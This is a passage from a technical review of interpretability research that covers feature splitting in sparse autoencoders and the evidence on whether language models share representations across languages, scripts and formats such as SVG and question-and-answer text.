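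A network could therefore represent both "dog" and "labrador", and an optimal dictionary of this type would still break up the hierarchy. Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text the SAE had trained on, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired on a large share of the text, including every time a certain grammatical latent fired. The clean separation of latents in the original test therefore depends partly on the SAE's training data.

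The theory also predicts that splitting can continue past the model's own features. If two latents with different directions fire on an input, a new latent that points at that input's activation vector can reconstruct it with less total activity. With enough latents, the loss reaches its minimum when each distinct direction in the data, measured from the decoder's offset, has its own latent. Inputs close to that offset may not need a latent.

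Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. They assume an ideal choice of latent activity for every input, but a standard SAE has to compute that activity with a simple encoder. They also don't show that a model lacks narrow features, because a model with separate features for labradors and poodles could yield the same split as one that combines "dog" with features for size and coat.

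### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested how much of a larger dictionary is new content and how much is a finer division of content already in a smaller one. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts latents from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, which is fitted to the same activations. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error adds information missing from the smaller dictionary, while one that raises the error duplicates information already there.

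Leask and colleagues couldn't test every combination of latents, so they sorted the latents by decoder direction. In GPT-2 small, latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error. They called these "novel latents" and the rest "reconstruction latents". The cut-off depends on the model, and they used 0.4 for two Gemma dictionaries.

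Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents gave 657 novel latents, or 43 per cent of the larger dictionary. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar latent. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that the same work found only a third of latents to be novel when a dictionary doubles, so the share may vary between pairs of dictionaries.

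The other 879 latents each resembled at least one latent in the smaller dictionary, which had only 768, so at least 111 of them must have shared a counterpart with another latent. Some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent. The larger dictionary's error was 18 per cent below the smaller one's original error, so roughly half of its advantage came from content that the smaller one had missed. The rest came from replacing the smaller dictionary's latents with their counterparts in the larger one, which also usually reduced the number active at once. A larger dictionary can thus reveal more of what the model represents while also dividing the content the smaller one already captured differently.

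### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a large dictionary were basic units by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on that dictionary's decoder directions. The meta-SAE represented each of 49,152 latents from GPT-2 small as a combination of about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents".

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of similar size.

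If the Einstein latent is just a sum of these parts, the model may not have an Einstein feature, just as it needn't have one for French texts about dogs. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remainder could include something specific to Einstein. Directions for related concepts would also overlap if the model stored Einstein separately but close to other scientists, as Bricken and colleagues expected. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE rebuilds decoder weights without testing activations or interventions, so it can't distinguish a composite from a separate feature with related neighbours.

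### Keeping the general latents

Bussmann and colleagues changed SAE training to discourage feature splitting. Their Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries within a larger one. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Dropping a general latent from the first group would worsen that group's reconstruction, even if narrower latents outside the group could cover the same cases.

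In a toy model with a known hierarchy of features, the Matryoshka SAE recovered both the general and the specific features, while a standard SAE absorbed the general ones. On the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents per token in both, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE, and averaged one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained 70 per cent of the variance, and the standard SAE explained 72 per cent.

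The model and the number of active latents were the same in both cases, so the training objective caused the difference between one latent per letter and three. Three latents for a letter therefore don't establish that the model has three features for it. However, as Shi and colleagues note, the Matryoshka method supplies a hierarchy in advance, so finding one with it doesn't show that the model uses it.

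### Repeated runs and random directions

If splitting were an accident of training, retraining the dictionary from different initial weights might give different latents. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 3,072 latents trained with different random seeds. In the first dictionary, 94 per cent of the latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent in the second.

Agreement between runs is lower in some other settings. Shi and colleagues report that Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output learned different features from different seeds, while SAEs trained to rebuild a layer's activations were stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappeared between runs carried most of the signal useful for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents mostly fired on rare words and spellings. As a group,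 though, they occupied similar subspaces in each run, which suggests that the runs divided the same information into latents differently.

Evidence of narrow habits would have to come from latents with rare triggers, so their instability is a serious problem. Latents that are stable across runs can mislead too. If absorbing "short" lowers the loss, it does so from any starting point, so every run may produce the same gap.

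Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested dictionaries on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one per feature. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents on every input, recovered 43 per cent. A dictionary can therefore be the right size and explain most of the variance but still miss most of the features.

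They also fitted dictionaries to Gemma 2 2B after fixing part of the SAE at random. In one control, the decoder directions never changed from their random starting values. In another, the directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. A third fixed the encoder, which largely determines when each latent fires. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, these controls should do much worse than a fully trained SAE.

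| Test | Controls | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Whether a description predicts when a latent fires | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches a feature. Shi and colleagues review an earlier experiment that supports this without using SAEs. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in BERT, an older language model. People found patterns for 80 per cent of the model's own coordinates and 82 per cent of random directions, but in only 14 per cent of random sets of sentences.

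The controls are only partly random, because the parts that the researchers didn't freeze were still trained on the model's activations. Fully trained dictionaries also do better on some tests, and their lead grew when a probe could use five latents instead of one. In work by Makelov and colleagues, a dictionary with a frozen random decoder was markedly worse at controlling how GPT-2 small tracks the people named in a sentence. The result from Korznikov and colleagues limits what several common scores can establish about latents, but it doesn't show that training learns nothing.

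### The case for atomic features

The case that feature splitting belongs to the model comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who earlier proved the bounds on how many features a linear map can read from a layer. They assume that a model builds its representation of each text from a fixed set of $M$ "atomic" features, of which at most $K$ are active at once, and that the features' directions are distinct enough to recover the active ones from the activation vector.

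They prove that such a set is unique, in that no other dictionary of this kind can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A smaller dictionary can describe them exactly only if it sometimes uses at least $2K$ active latents.

The theorem requires features to vary in strength, so the example of French and dogs does not contradict it. In that example each feature is either present or absent, and the three latents need only one active at a time where the two features need two. When both features are present, their sum is always the same vector, so one latent can represent it. If a text can be entirely French and only slightly about a dog, or the reverse, the sum can point in many directions, and no single latent can reconstruct them all. How far splitting misleads may therefore depend on whether a model's features vary in strength or are simply present or absent.

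In practice, a dictionary is usually too small to hold every atomic feature. Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle for this case. Rank the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active. A dictionary of size $F$ recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=F+1}^{M} p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. The sum is the total frequency of the features that wouldn't fit even if the dictionary held the $F$ most common ones. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries recover more features, in order of frequency.

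Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. That person might find it handy to invent a word, "sidewalktree", for the view. But describing a tree anywhere else would then take "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk", which is no shorter than using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". Separate words work better when the situations vary enough.

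The guarantee is weak for realistic frequencies. If frequency falls as $i^{-2}$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows like $\sqrt{F}$, so a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 5.7 times as many. Under Zipf's law, where frequency falls as $1/i$, the guaranteed number barely grows until the dictionary holds nearly every feature. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, and Peng and colleagues regard the bound as loose.

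The theorem also assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss. A failure of this assumption may explain why SAEs recovered the true directions poorly in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. With the right choice of active latents, the true directions would have left almost no error, but the trained SAEs left nearly 30 per cent of the variance unexplained.

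### Tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two text embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and the other, Nemotron, built on Llama. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and allowed more latents to be active in larger dictionaries, from 32 to 128.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Of the directions in the dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6 per cent for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had one-to-one matches at each of the five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Random directions would be very unlikely to produce this result, because in thousands of dimensions two sets drawn separately would almost never contain a pair that reached the matching threshold of 0.7.

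A match in direction doesn't rule out splitting, however. In the example of French and dogs, the latent for "French without a dog" keeps the direction $v_A$ but no longer fires on every French text. The combined latent's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with $v_A$, just enough to count as a match. Comparing when latents fire is a better test. By that measure, 59.7 per cent of Gemini latents and 66.4 per cent of Nemotron latents persisted, so most of the agreement remains.

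Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share latents for features that are common in both sets. Across five datasets, pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 latents shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave a median overlap of 1 per cent and at most 15 per cent. Similarity between the datasets alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the overlap between the dictionaries.

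The most surprising prediction is that a general latent lost to splitting will return in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested this with a hierarchy of prefixes, in which "a" is the parent of "ab", "ap" and "as". For the Gemini dictionaries, the table shows what share of the texts with each prefix made the latents fire.

| Dictionary size | General "a" latent on "ab", "ap" and "as" | Separate latents for the three prefixes |
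|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96, 0.88, 0.99 | None |
| 2,048 | 0.24, 0.34, 0.39 | 0.87, 0.89, 0.78 |
| 131,072 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.77 |

In a dictionary with 2,048 latents, the general latent missed most of the cases that the narrow latents covered, but with 131,072 latents, the general and narrow latents all fired. Recovery was also best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, the two largest sizes, at every level of two other hierarchies, one of places and one of species.

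Peng and colleagues explain the dip in the middle by comparing latents to molecules made of atomic features. Suppose the features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one latent learns a blend that fires on all pets. One with room for two learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. One with room for three can have a latent for each feature. On this account, the San Francisco latents that cluster together in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries are molecules that share a component for the region.

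The number of active latents mattered as much as the size of the dictionary. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the "a" latent no longer disappeared and returned. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from limiting the number of active latents too tightly. This supports the idea that features are atomic, but it also means that much of the reported splitting could come from researchers' own settings.

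### What survives from each side

The results of Dorrell and of Peng and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Dorrell's dictionaries penalize all latent activity, so replacing a parent and child with a single latent always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents. While an input is below that limit, keeping the parent active alongside the child adds no penalty. If the limit is too tight, merging the two makes room for another latent, so training favors splitting again.

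The findings on persistence and stitching are also compatible, because Peng and colleagues asked how many latents in a small dictionary survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues asked how many latents in a larger dictionary are new. Most of the 4,096 latents in the small dictionary could persist while the other 127,000 or so in the largest dictionary were a mixture of new features, fragments and combinations.

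The objections to splitting therefore don't rule out all the structure that dictionaries find. Many latents reappear across dictionary sizes, seeds and datasets, and novel latents capture activity that smaller dictionaries miss. But the objections do undermine using the number of narrow latents to infer the number of narrow features. The several million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary can't serve as a lower bound on the model's features if an unknown share of them are combinations.

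The evidence for atomic features is also strongest for common features, whereas narrow habits would have rare triggers. Peng and colleagues found that common features were the most likely to persist, as their theory predicts. Most of the rare latents appear only in the largest dictionaries, so there is no larger dictionary to check them against.

Comparing the two embedding models gives a partial check. In their largest dictionaries, about 11,000 latents, or 8 per cent, fired on much the same texts in both. Some of these were quite narrow, including one for mechanical bearings and one for milkvetch, a group of plants. Features that specific are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. But both models are built to summarise texts, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal layers of a model that generates text.

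Even a latent that reappears everywhere might describe a distinction that later layers don't use. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that a property with only two possible values was spread over at least ten latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that these latents had distinct effects on the model's behaviour and found none. Such a study would alter one narrow direction at a time and check whether the output changed in a way the broader feature couldn't account for.

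## Whether larger models share representations across languages and formats

Content that appears in several forms gives a more direct test of whether training produces compact models. For example, a fact about a company can appear in English and Arabic, and a sorting method can appear in Python and Haskell. A model could learn one shared representation of the content, plus some machinery for reading and writing each form. It could also learn a separate representation for each form, which Howe and Wingate (2026) call compartmentalization in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. The test is more direct because researchers know in advance that a compact solution exists, which they can't assume for a collection of habits.

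### Two pressures to share

Sharing representations across languages saves parameters. Suppose a body of facts takes $s$ parameters to store, and each language takes another $e$ for its own words and grammar. With $c$ languages, storing the facts once takes $s + ce$ parameters in total, and storing them separately for each language takes $c(s + e)$, so sharing saves $(c-1)s$. If the model already has enough parameters for everything else, the saving does little to lower its loss.

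Sharing can also save room in a layer's activations. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) treats a layer that serves several tasks as a channel that can carry at most $C$ bits about the input. Let $Z$ be the layer's activation and $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$ the correct answers on the $T$ tasks. The information that $Z$ gives about each answer, added up over the tasks, is then limited by

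$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z; Y_t) \;\le\; C + \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(Y_t) - H(Y_1, \dots, Y_T)\right),$$

where $H$ is entropy and the bracket measures how much the answers overlap. If two yes-or-no tasks always have the same answer, and it is yes half the time, one bit in the layer supplies both tasks with a full bit each. If the answers are independent, the same bit can supply only one bit in total, so the tasks compete for it. Two languages seldom compete in this way, because most texts are in a single language. As with rare habits, storing their content separately mainly costs parameters.

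The other pressure toward shared representations comes from pooling training data. Suppose a model needs 100 examples to learn a fact, which appears 60 times in English and 60 times in Arabic. Separate representations would each get too few examples, but a shared one would get all 120. This advantage remains when the model has spare capacity, but it shrinks when each language has enough examples of its own, so it should matter most for rare content.

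More sharing in larger models would not show that they are short of capacity, since pooling could also explain it. But pooling may have little effect early in training, because an Arabic example can improve the model's English only through weights that both languages already use in the same way, and the model may have few of those at that stage.

### The early case for tight capacity

Work on multilingual BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, supported the idea that a shortage of parameters forces models to share representations across languages. The model aligned words and sentences across languages without being trained on translations. Dufter and Schütze (2020) suggested in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* that it had too few parameters to handle each language separately.

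One experiment used English and a copy of English with the same grammar and word frequencies. Every token in the copy had a different number, so the two versions had no words in common. The experiment compared a model 64 dimensions wide with one 768 dimensions wide, both trained on the same 17,000 sentences from the New Testament. Each model's score was the fraction of words or sentences whose nearest match in the other version was the correct one, so a perfect score was 1.

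The researchers also removed some of the links between the two versions. They gave each one its own position vectors, which mark a token's place in the text, and its own special tokens, such as the mask. They also stopped a step in BERT's training that sometimes puts a random word from one version into a text in the other.

| Links between the two versions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
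| All kept | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| All three removed | 0.12 | 0.00 |

With every link in place, the large model still aligned the two versions fairly well. Extra capacity had a much bigger effect once the position vectors were separate. This suggests that capacity matters most when the two versions have little else in common, but the experiment doesn't isolate capacity. The large model also trained with a lower learning rate, memorised its small dataset and did worse on new text. Most of its alignment appeared only after this overfitting had begun, when one would not expect a shortage of capacity to start.

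The data mattered at least as much as model size. The small model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.25 when the two versions came from different halves of the text, and to 0.01 when one version had its word order reversed. Dufter and Schütze also doubted that anyone could easily build a model with more capacity than Wikipedias in 104 languages would need.

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, made the capacity argument exact for a simple network. It has $k$ tasks, a shared matrix $B$ with $r$ columns, and a separate output vector $A_i$ for each task. With inputs $X_i$ and answers $y_i$, training minimises

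$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert X_i B A_i - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

Let $\theta_i$ be the best solution for task $i$ alone. If $r \ge k$, each $\theta_i$ can have its own column of $B$, and $A_i$ can select that column. Every task then gets its best solution, so the training loss is as low as possible. With fewer columns than tasks, some tasks usually have to share columns.

The separate solutions have a drawback that the training loss doesn't measure. A solution trained on one task with little data may overfit, whereas a shared column could also draw on the other tasks' data. Wu and colleagues therefore recommended limiting the shared module's capacity to force some transfer. In this setting, ample capacity removes the pressure to share, and the benefit of pooling data shows only on new examples. A language model that sees most of its text once differs because each new batch also tests what it has learned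 so far.

They tested the advice on six text classification tasks. The best separate networks had a combined size of 1,205, while a network shared by all six tasks did best at size 100 and raised overall accuracy from 82.6 to 85.1 per cent. However, they tried shared sizes only up to 500, and two of the six tasks did worse with sharing. The result supports using a modest shared module for these tasks, but it is weak evidence about models trained on trillions of words.

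### More overlap in a larger Claude model

In the best-known comparison, overlap between languages rose with model size, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models shared less because they had more room. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightest of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents across all layers. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the network's neurons add at each layer, rather than the activations themselves.

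The researchers first asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, latents for smallness and for opposites led to latents for largeness, while other latents determined the language of the answer. Of the 27 latents in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to remain in each language's simplified diagram.

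Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing "small" with "hot" worked in the same way. The model can therefore use these representations across languages, but the change from opposites to synonyms took effect only at about four times the natural strength, well outside the model's usual range.

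To see how general this was, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they recorded the latents that were active anywhere in each version. If these sets are $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number active in both divided by the number active in either. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provided a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers, which deal with the words of a particular language, and highest in the middle. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the increase was especially clear for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the larger model's shared proportion at more than twice that of the smaller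 one.

A larger model can share a higher proportion of its representations across languages and still have more separate ones. Suppose 100 latents are active for each of two languages in a small model, and 20 are common to both. The overlap is $20/180$, or 11 per cent. If a larger model has 200 active latents per language and shares 80, the overlap is $80/320$, or 25 per cent. The shared proportion has more than doubled, but the number of latents specific to each language has also risen, from 80 to 120. Extra capacity could therefore go to both shared and language-specific latents.

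The comparison also involves only two models, and Anthropic did not publish the size of either. The models may differ in training data as well as size, and each needs its own dictionary. If a dictionary splits a shared feature into a French latent and an English latent, the measured overlap between languages falls even though the model is unchanged.

Text length also affects the measure. In a re-examination in the September 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers found that overlap rises as the samples get longer. Chance alone can produce such a rise. A latent that fires at random on 1 per cent of tokens has about a 10 per cent chance of firing in a text of ten tokens and a 63 per cent chance in a text of 100. For such latents, the expected overlap between two unrelated texts would rise from about 5 per cent to 46 per cent.

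The overlap between matching English and French paragraphs could come from chance, or from the model building a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. To test this, the researchers compared only the first sentences of each pair, and then only the last. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so chance should produce similar overlap in both, but the last sentences overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first, as would be expected if the model had by then worked out how the topics differ. Both results favour shared meaning, although Anthropic asks readers to treat the updates reporting them as informal lab notes. Neither test compares models of different sizes.

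### Shared features in other formats

The October 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* extends the finding beyond languages. Using SAEs on a middle layer, the researchers found a latent that fires on prose about eyes in several languages, on the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, and on the circles that represent eyes in SVG image code with all comments and labels removed. Other latents did the same for mouths, noses, dogs and cats, in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

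These latents depend on context. An "@" sign doesn't activate the eye latent by itself, but it does after a few characters that outline a head. Some latents affect what the model draws. When the researchers suppressed one that normally activates before the word "smile", the model drew a frown both in SVG and in keyboard characters. Latents that predict an upcoming word worked better for changing drawings than latents that respond to a word already present. These examples show that a model can reuse a representation in formats with few tokens in common. However, the researchers chose the examples by hand and did not estimate what share of latents respond to more than one format.

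Studies of open models find similar overlap for grammar. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained SAEs on one layer of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and of Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They then trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as gender or tense, from the same layer, and picked out the 32 latents that most influenced each classifier. For the same property in different languages, up to about 21 of the 32 latents were the same. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

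Removing every latent that mattered for at least two languages cut the classifiers' average accuracy on Llama to 61 per cent, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those latents cut it to 64 per cent, so a few representations carried most of the grammatical information the classifiers used. However, both SAEs were trained mainly on English text and may have missed features specific to Turkish or Hebrew, which would make sharing look more complete than it is. The two models are also about the same size, so comparing them provides no evidence about the effect of scale.

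Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided that bias by training their transcoders on equal amounts of five languages. They scored each latent by how evenly it fired across the languages. A latent that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally in two scores 0.43, and one that fires equally in all five scores 1. In 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The pattern was the same whether English made up 90 per cent or 20 per cent of the training text, and it also appeared in a model trained on no English.

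The pattern was absent in models with four layers. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that it appears only above a minimum model size, but the smaller models had also trained on simple stories instead of web text. Another weakness is that their score would count a latent for commas as multilingual. To supplement the score, they traced how latents led to particular answers and found that the middle steps grouped words with the same meaning in different languages.

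### Copies of English that stay separate

All of these studies looked for sharing in finished models. Howe and Wingate asked whether training produces shared representations when sharing is certain to help. Like Dufter and Schütze, they made copies of English with separate tokens. If the original vocabulary has $V$ tokens, token $t$ in copy $j$ becomes token $jV + t$. Each text appears in one of $c$ copies, and the data is split equally among them. The copies differ only in their token numbers.

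They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to 0.98 billion parameters, on about 131 billion tokens. The final loss rose with the number of copies at every size. A model with 41.9 million parameters took five times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight copies as with one. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, the loss was 0.15 nats higher with two copies than with one, and 0.31 nats higher with four. An increase of 0.15 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 14 per cent less probability on average. Two copies raised the loss by about the same amount in the model with nearly a billion parameters, so the increase did not shrink over that range.

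The failure is worse than it appears from these figures, because each added copy came with its own word vectors, which made the model larger. With eight copies, the model grew from 14.7 million to 73.4 million parameters but still did worse.

A further experiment helps to show that the copies competed for capacity. Howe and Wingate replaced the second copy of English with Russian or with random tokens. Russian raised the loss on English, as the second copy of English had. Random tokens did not, although they took up just as much of the training data, so the increase came from having to model a second set of patterns.

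The model could avoid this penalty without more capacity. When the researchers gave matching tokens the same word vectors at the start of training and let them drift apart afterwards, the penalty disappeared. They also took a model trained on one copy and duplicated its word vectors and output weights to make up to eight copies. It recovered its original performance in no more than 2 per cent of the original number of training steps. A shared solution with lower loss therefore fits in the network, but training from ordinary random weights doesn't reach it.

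Howe and Wingate added translations, which were examples in which the same text appeared in one copy and then in another. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with few copies their loss on ordinary text hardly changed. In the model with 14.7 million parameters, the translations reduced the penalty only with eight copies. The largest model behaved similarly, and with eight copies it improved only when translated pairs made up half of its data. Adding a training objective that pulled the representations of matching texts together in a middle layer removed 83 to 84 per cent of the penalty with six or eight copies, 26 per cent with four, and none with two.

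Howe and Wingate have no explanation for this pattern. It is roughly what a pressure to save capacity would produce, because eight copies waste far more room than two. The effect of weight decay, which favours smaller weights, also fits. It lowered the number of copies at which translations helped from eight to six, provided that translations made up three quarters of the data. Without translations, weight decay made almost no difference. A preference for compact solutions may help training adopt a shared representation when the data point towards one, but be too weak to produce one without such data.

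### Formats that compete

Howe and Wingate also tested two ordinary formats for the same facts. They invented 15,000 people and described each in a short biography and in question-and-answer pairs, with ten phrasings for every fact. They measured how often a model with 35 million parameters completed a biography correctly.

| Training data | Biography recall |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
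| Both formats, with separate tokens | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with the same tokens | 18.8% |

In all conditions that included questions, the model answered almost all of them correctly. Since the facts were the same in both formats, a model that stored them once should have done well on both. Instead, the model learned the questions, which are less ambiguous, at the expense of the biographies.

Recall was worse when the formats used the same tokens. Separate tokens kept the formats from sharing anything but also gave each format some parameters of its own, which seems to have protected recall of the biographies. The last two rows are the cleaner comparison, because adding questions to the data may also have reduced the number of biographies the model saw. The model was small for the number of facts, so saving room should have been especially valuable, but the shortage of capacity made the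 formats compete instead of leading the model to merge them.

The test on real languages was less conclusive. Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, using either the usual tokens or entirely separate tokens for each language. The loss on English was nearly the same either way, and higher than in models trained on English alone. The larger models had seen too little text for a fair test, and most of the paper's results come from a single training run per setting. The researchers make no claim about multilingual models at greater scale, and they warn that compartmentalization may disappear altogether in larger models.

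### Facts that don't cross languages

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, have since extended the test to 7 billion parameters. They inserted 2,048 facts about invented people and things into the training text, and varied how often each appeared in two languages. They then fitted the accuracy on questions in language $A$ about fact $f$ as

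$$\text{accuracy}_A(f) = \alpha + \beta_A N_A(f) + \beta_B N_B(f),$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each language. The transfer score is $100 \times \beta_B/\beta_A$, averaged over both directions. At 5 per cent, seeing a fact 100 times in Arabic helps the model answer in English about as much as seeing it five times in English.

| Training text | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
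|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English tokens | 12.6% | 12.5% |

The small negative values come from noise and amount to no transfer. Larger models transferred slightly more between English and Arabic, but not between the copies of English. Training both copies on the same text, apart from the invented facts, did not increase transfer either.

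Gaber and colleagues could make the copies share representations by linking their word vectors. The transfer score was 8.6 per cent when matching tokens had 20 per cent of their vectors in common, and 82.7 per cent when they had 50 per cent in common. When the vectors started out identical but were allowed to drift apart, the score was 78.6 per cent. Howe and Wingate had found no remaining penalty in loss after the same kind of start, so loss may miss some of the separation that a test of individual facts detects.

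For Arabic, the researchers used a dictionary to replace each word with the tokens of an English word with the same meaning, but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. The last row of the table shows the scores. When they shuffled the dictionary, keeping the same tokens but not the meanings, the score in the smaller model was only 3.0 per cent. Shared tokens therefore help when they mean the same thing in both languages. Even with matching meanings, seven eighths of the possible transfer was missing, and the larger model did no better than the smaller one.

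### Why the measurements disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of sharing. Lindsey and colleagues measured whether the same latents fire, while Gaber and colleagues measured whether a fact learned in one language is available in another. A model can have shared features for "company" and "bicycle" and still fail to connect them to a name in Arabic script that it has seen only in its English spelling. Common concepts and grammar could therefore be shared while rare facts stay separate. This difference may not show up in the loss. The smaller English–Arabic model in Gaber and colleagues' study predicted English slightly better than a model trained only on the English half of its data, so it had gained something from the Arabic text, but almost none of the invented facts had transferred between languages.

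Similar structure is also weak evidence of sharing. In the models trained on two copies of English, Gaber and colleagues could largely align the two sets of word vectors with a linear map. The models had learned the same pattern twice, but matching tokens did not have similar vectors.

Measuring accuracy instead of relative benefit can also make larger models appear to share more between languages. Suppose 100 English examples raise accuracy in English by 20 points in a small model and 40 in a large one, while 100 Arabic examples raise it by 1 point and 2 points. The gain from Arabic has doubled, but Arabic examples still help only 5 per cent as much as English ones. Gaber and colleagues think this may be why Li and colleagues earlier found that knowledge gaps between languages narrow as models get larger.

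Real languages also have links that the copies lack, such as shared names, numbers and borrowed words. Dufter and Schütze's copies kept a few links, which may explain why a model with less than a million parameters aligned them so well. Howe and Wingate's models had no learned position vectors, the link whose removal did the most damage to Dufter and Schütze's model. Links may also explain why size helped Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic models but not the ones with copied English. Claude's training data presumably contain many translations and mixed-language texts, but these may not be enough by themselves to produce shared representations. Howe and Wingate's translated pairs often failed to help, and when Gaber and colleagues mixed English and Arabic words within documents, the transfer score reached only 2.2 per cent.

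Longer training is a less convincing explanation. Alignment appeared late in Dufter and Schütze's models, but Howe and Wingate trained theirs on 6 to 5,000 times as much text as is usually considered efficient for their size, and the copies stayed separate.

Size remains a possible explanation, since the controlled experiments stop at 7 billion parameters and commercial models may be far larger. Such models still show some separation between languages. Howe and Wingate cite Goldman and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models, when answering without step-by-step reasoning, often failed to recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia had it only in another. Nobody has published a comparable test with known training data at that scale.

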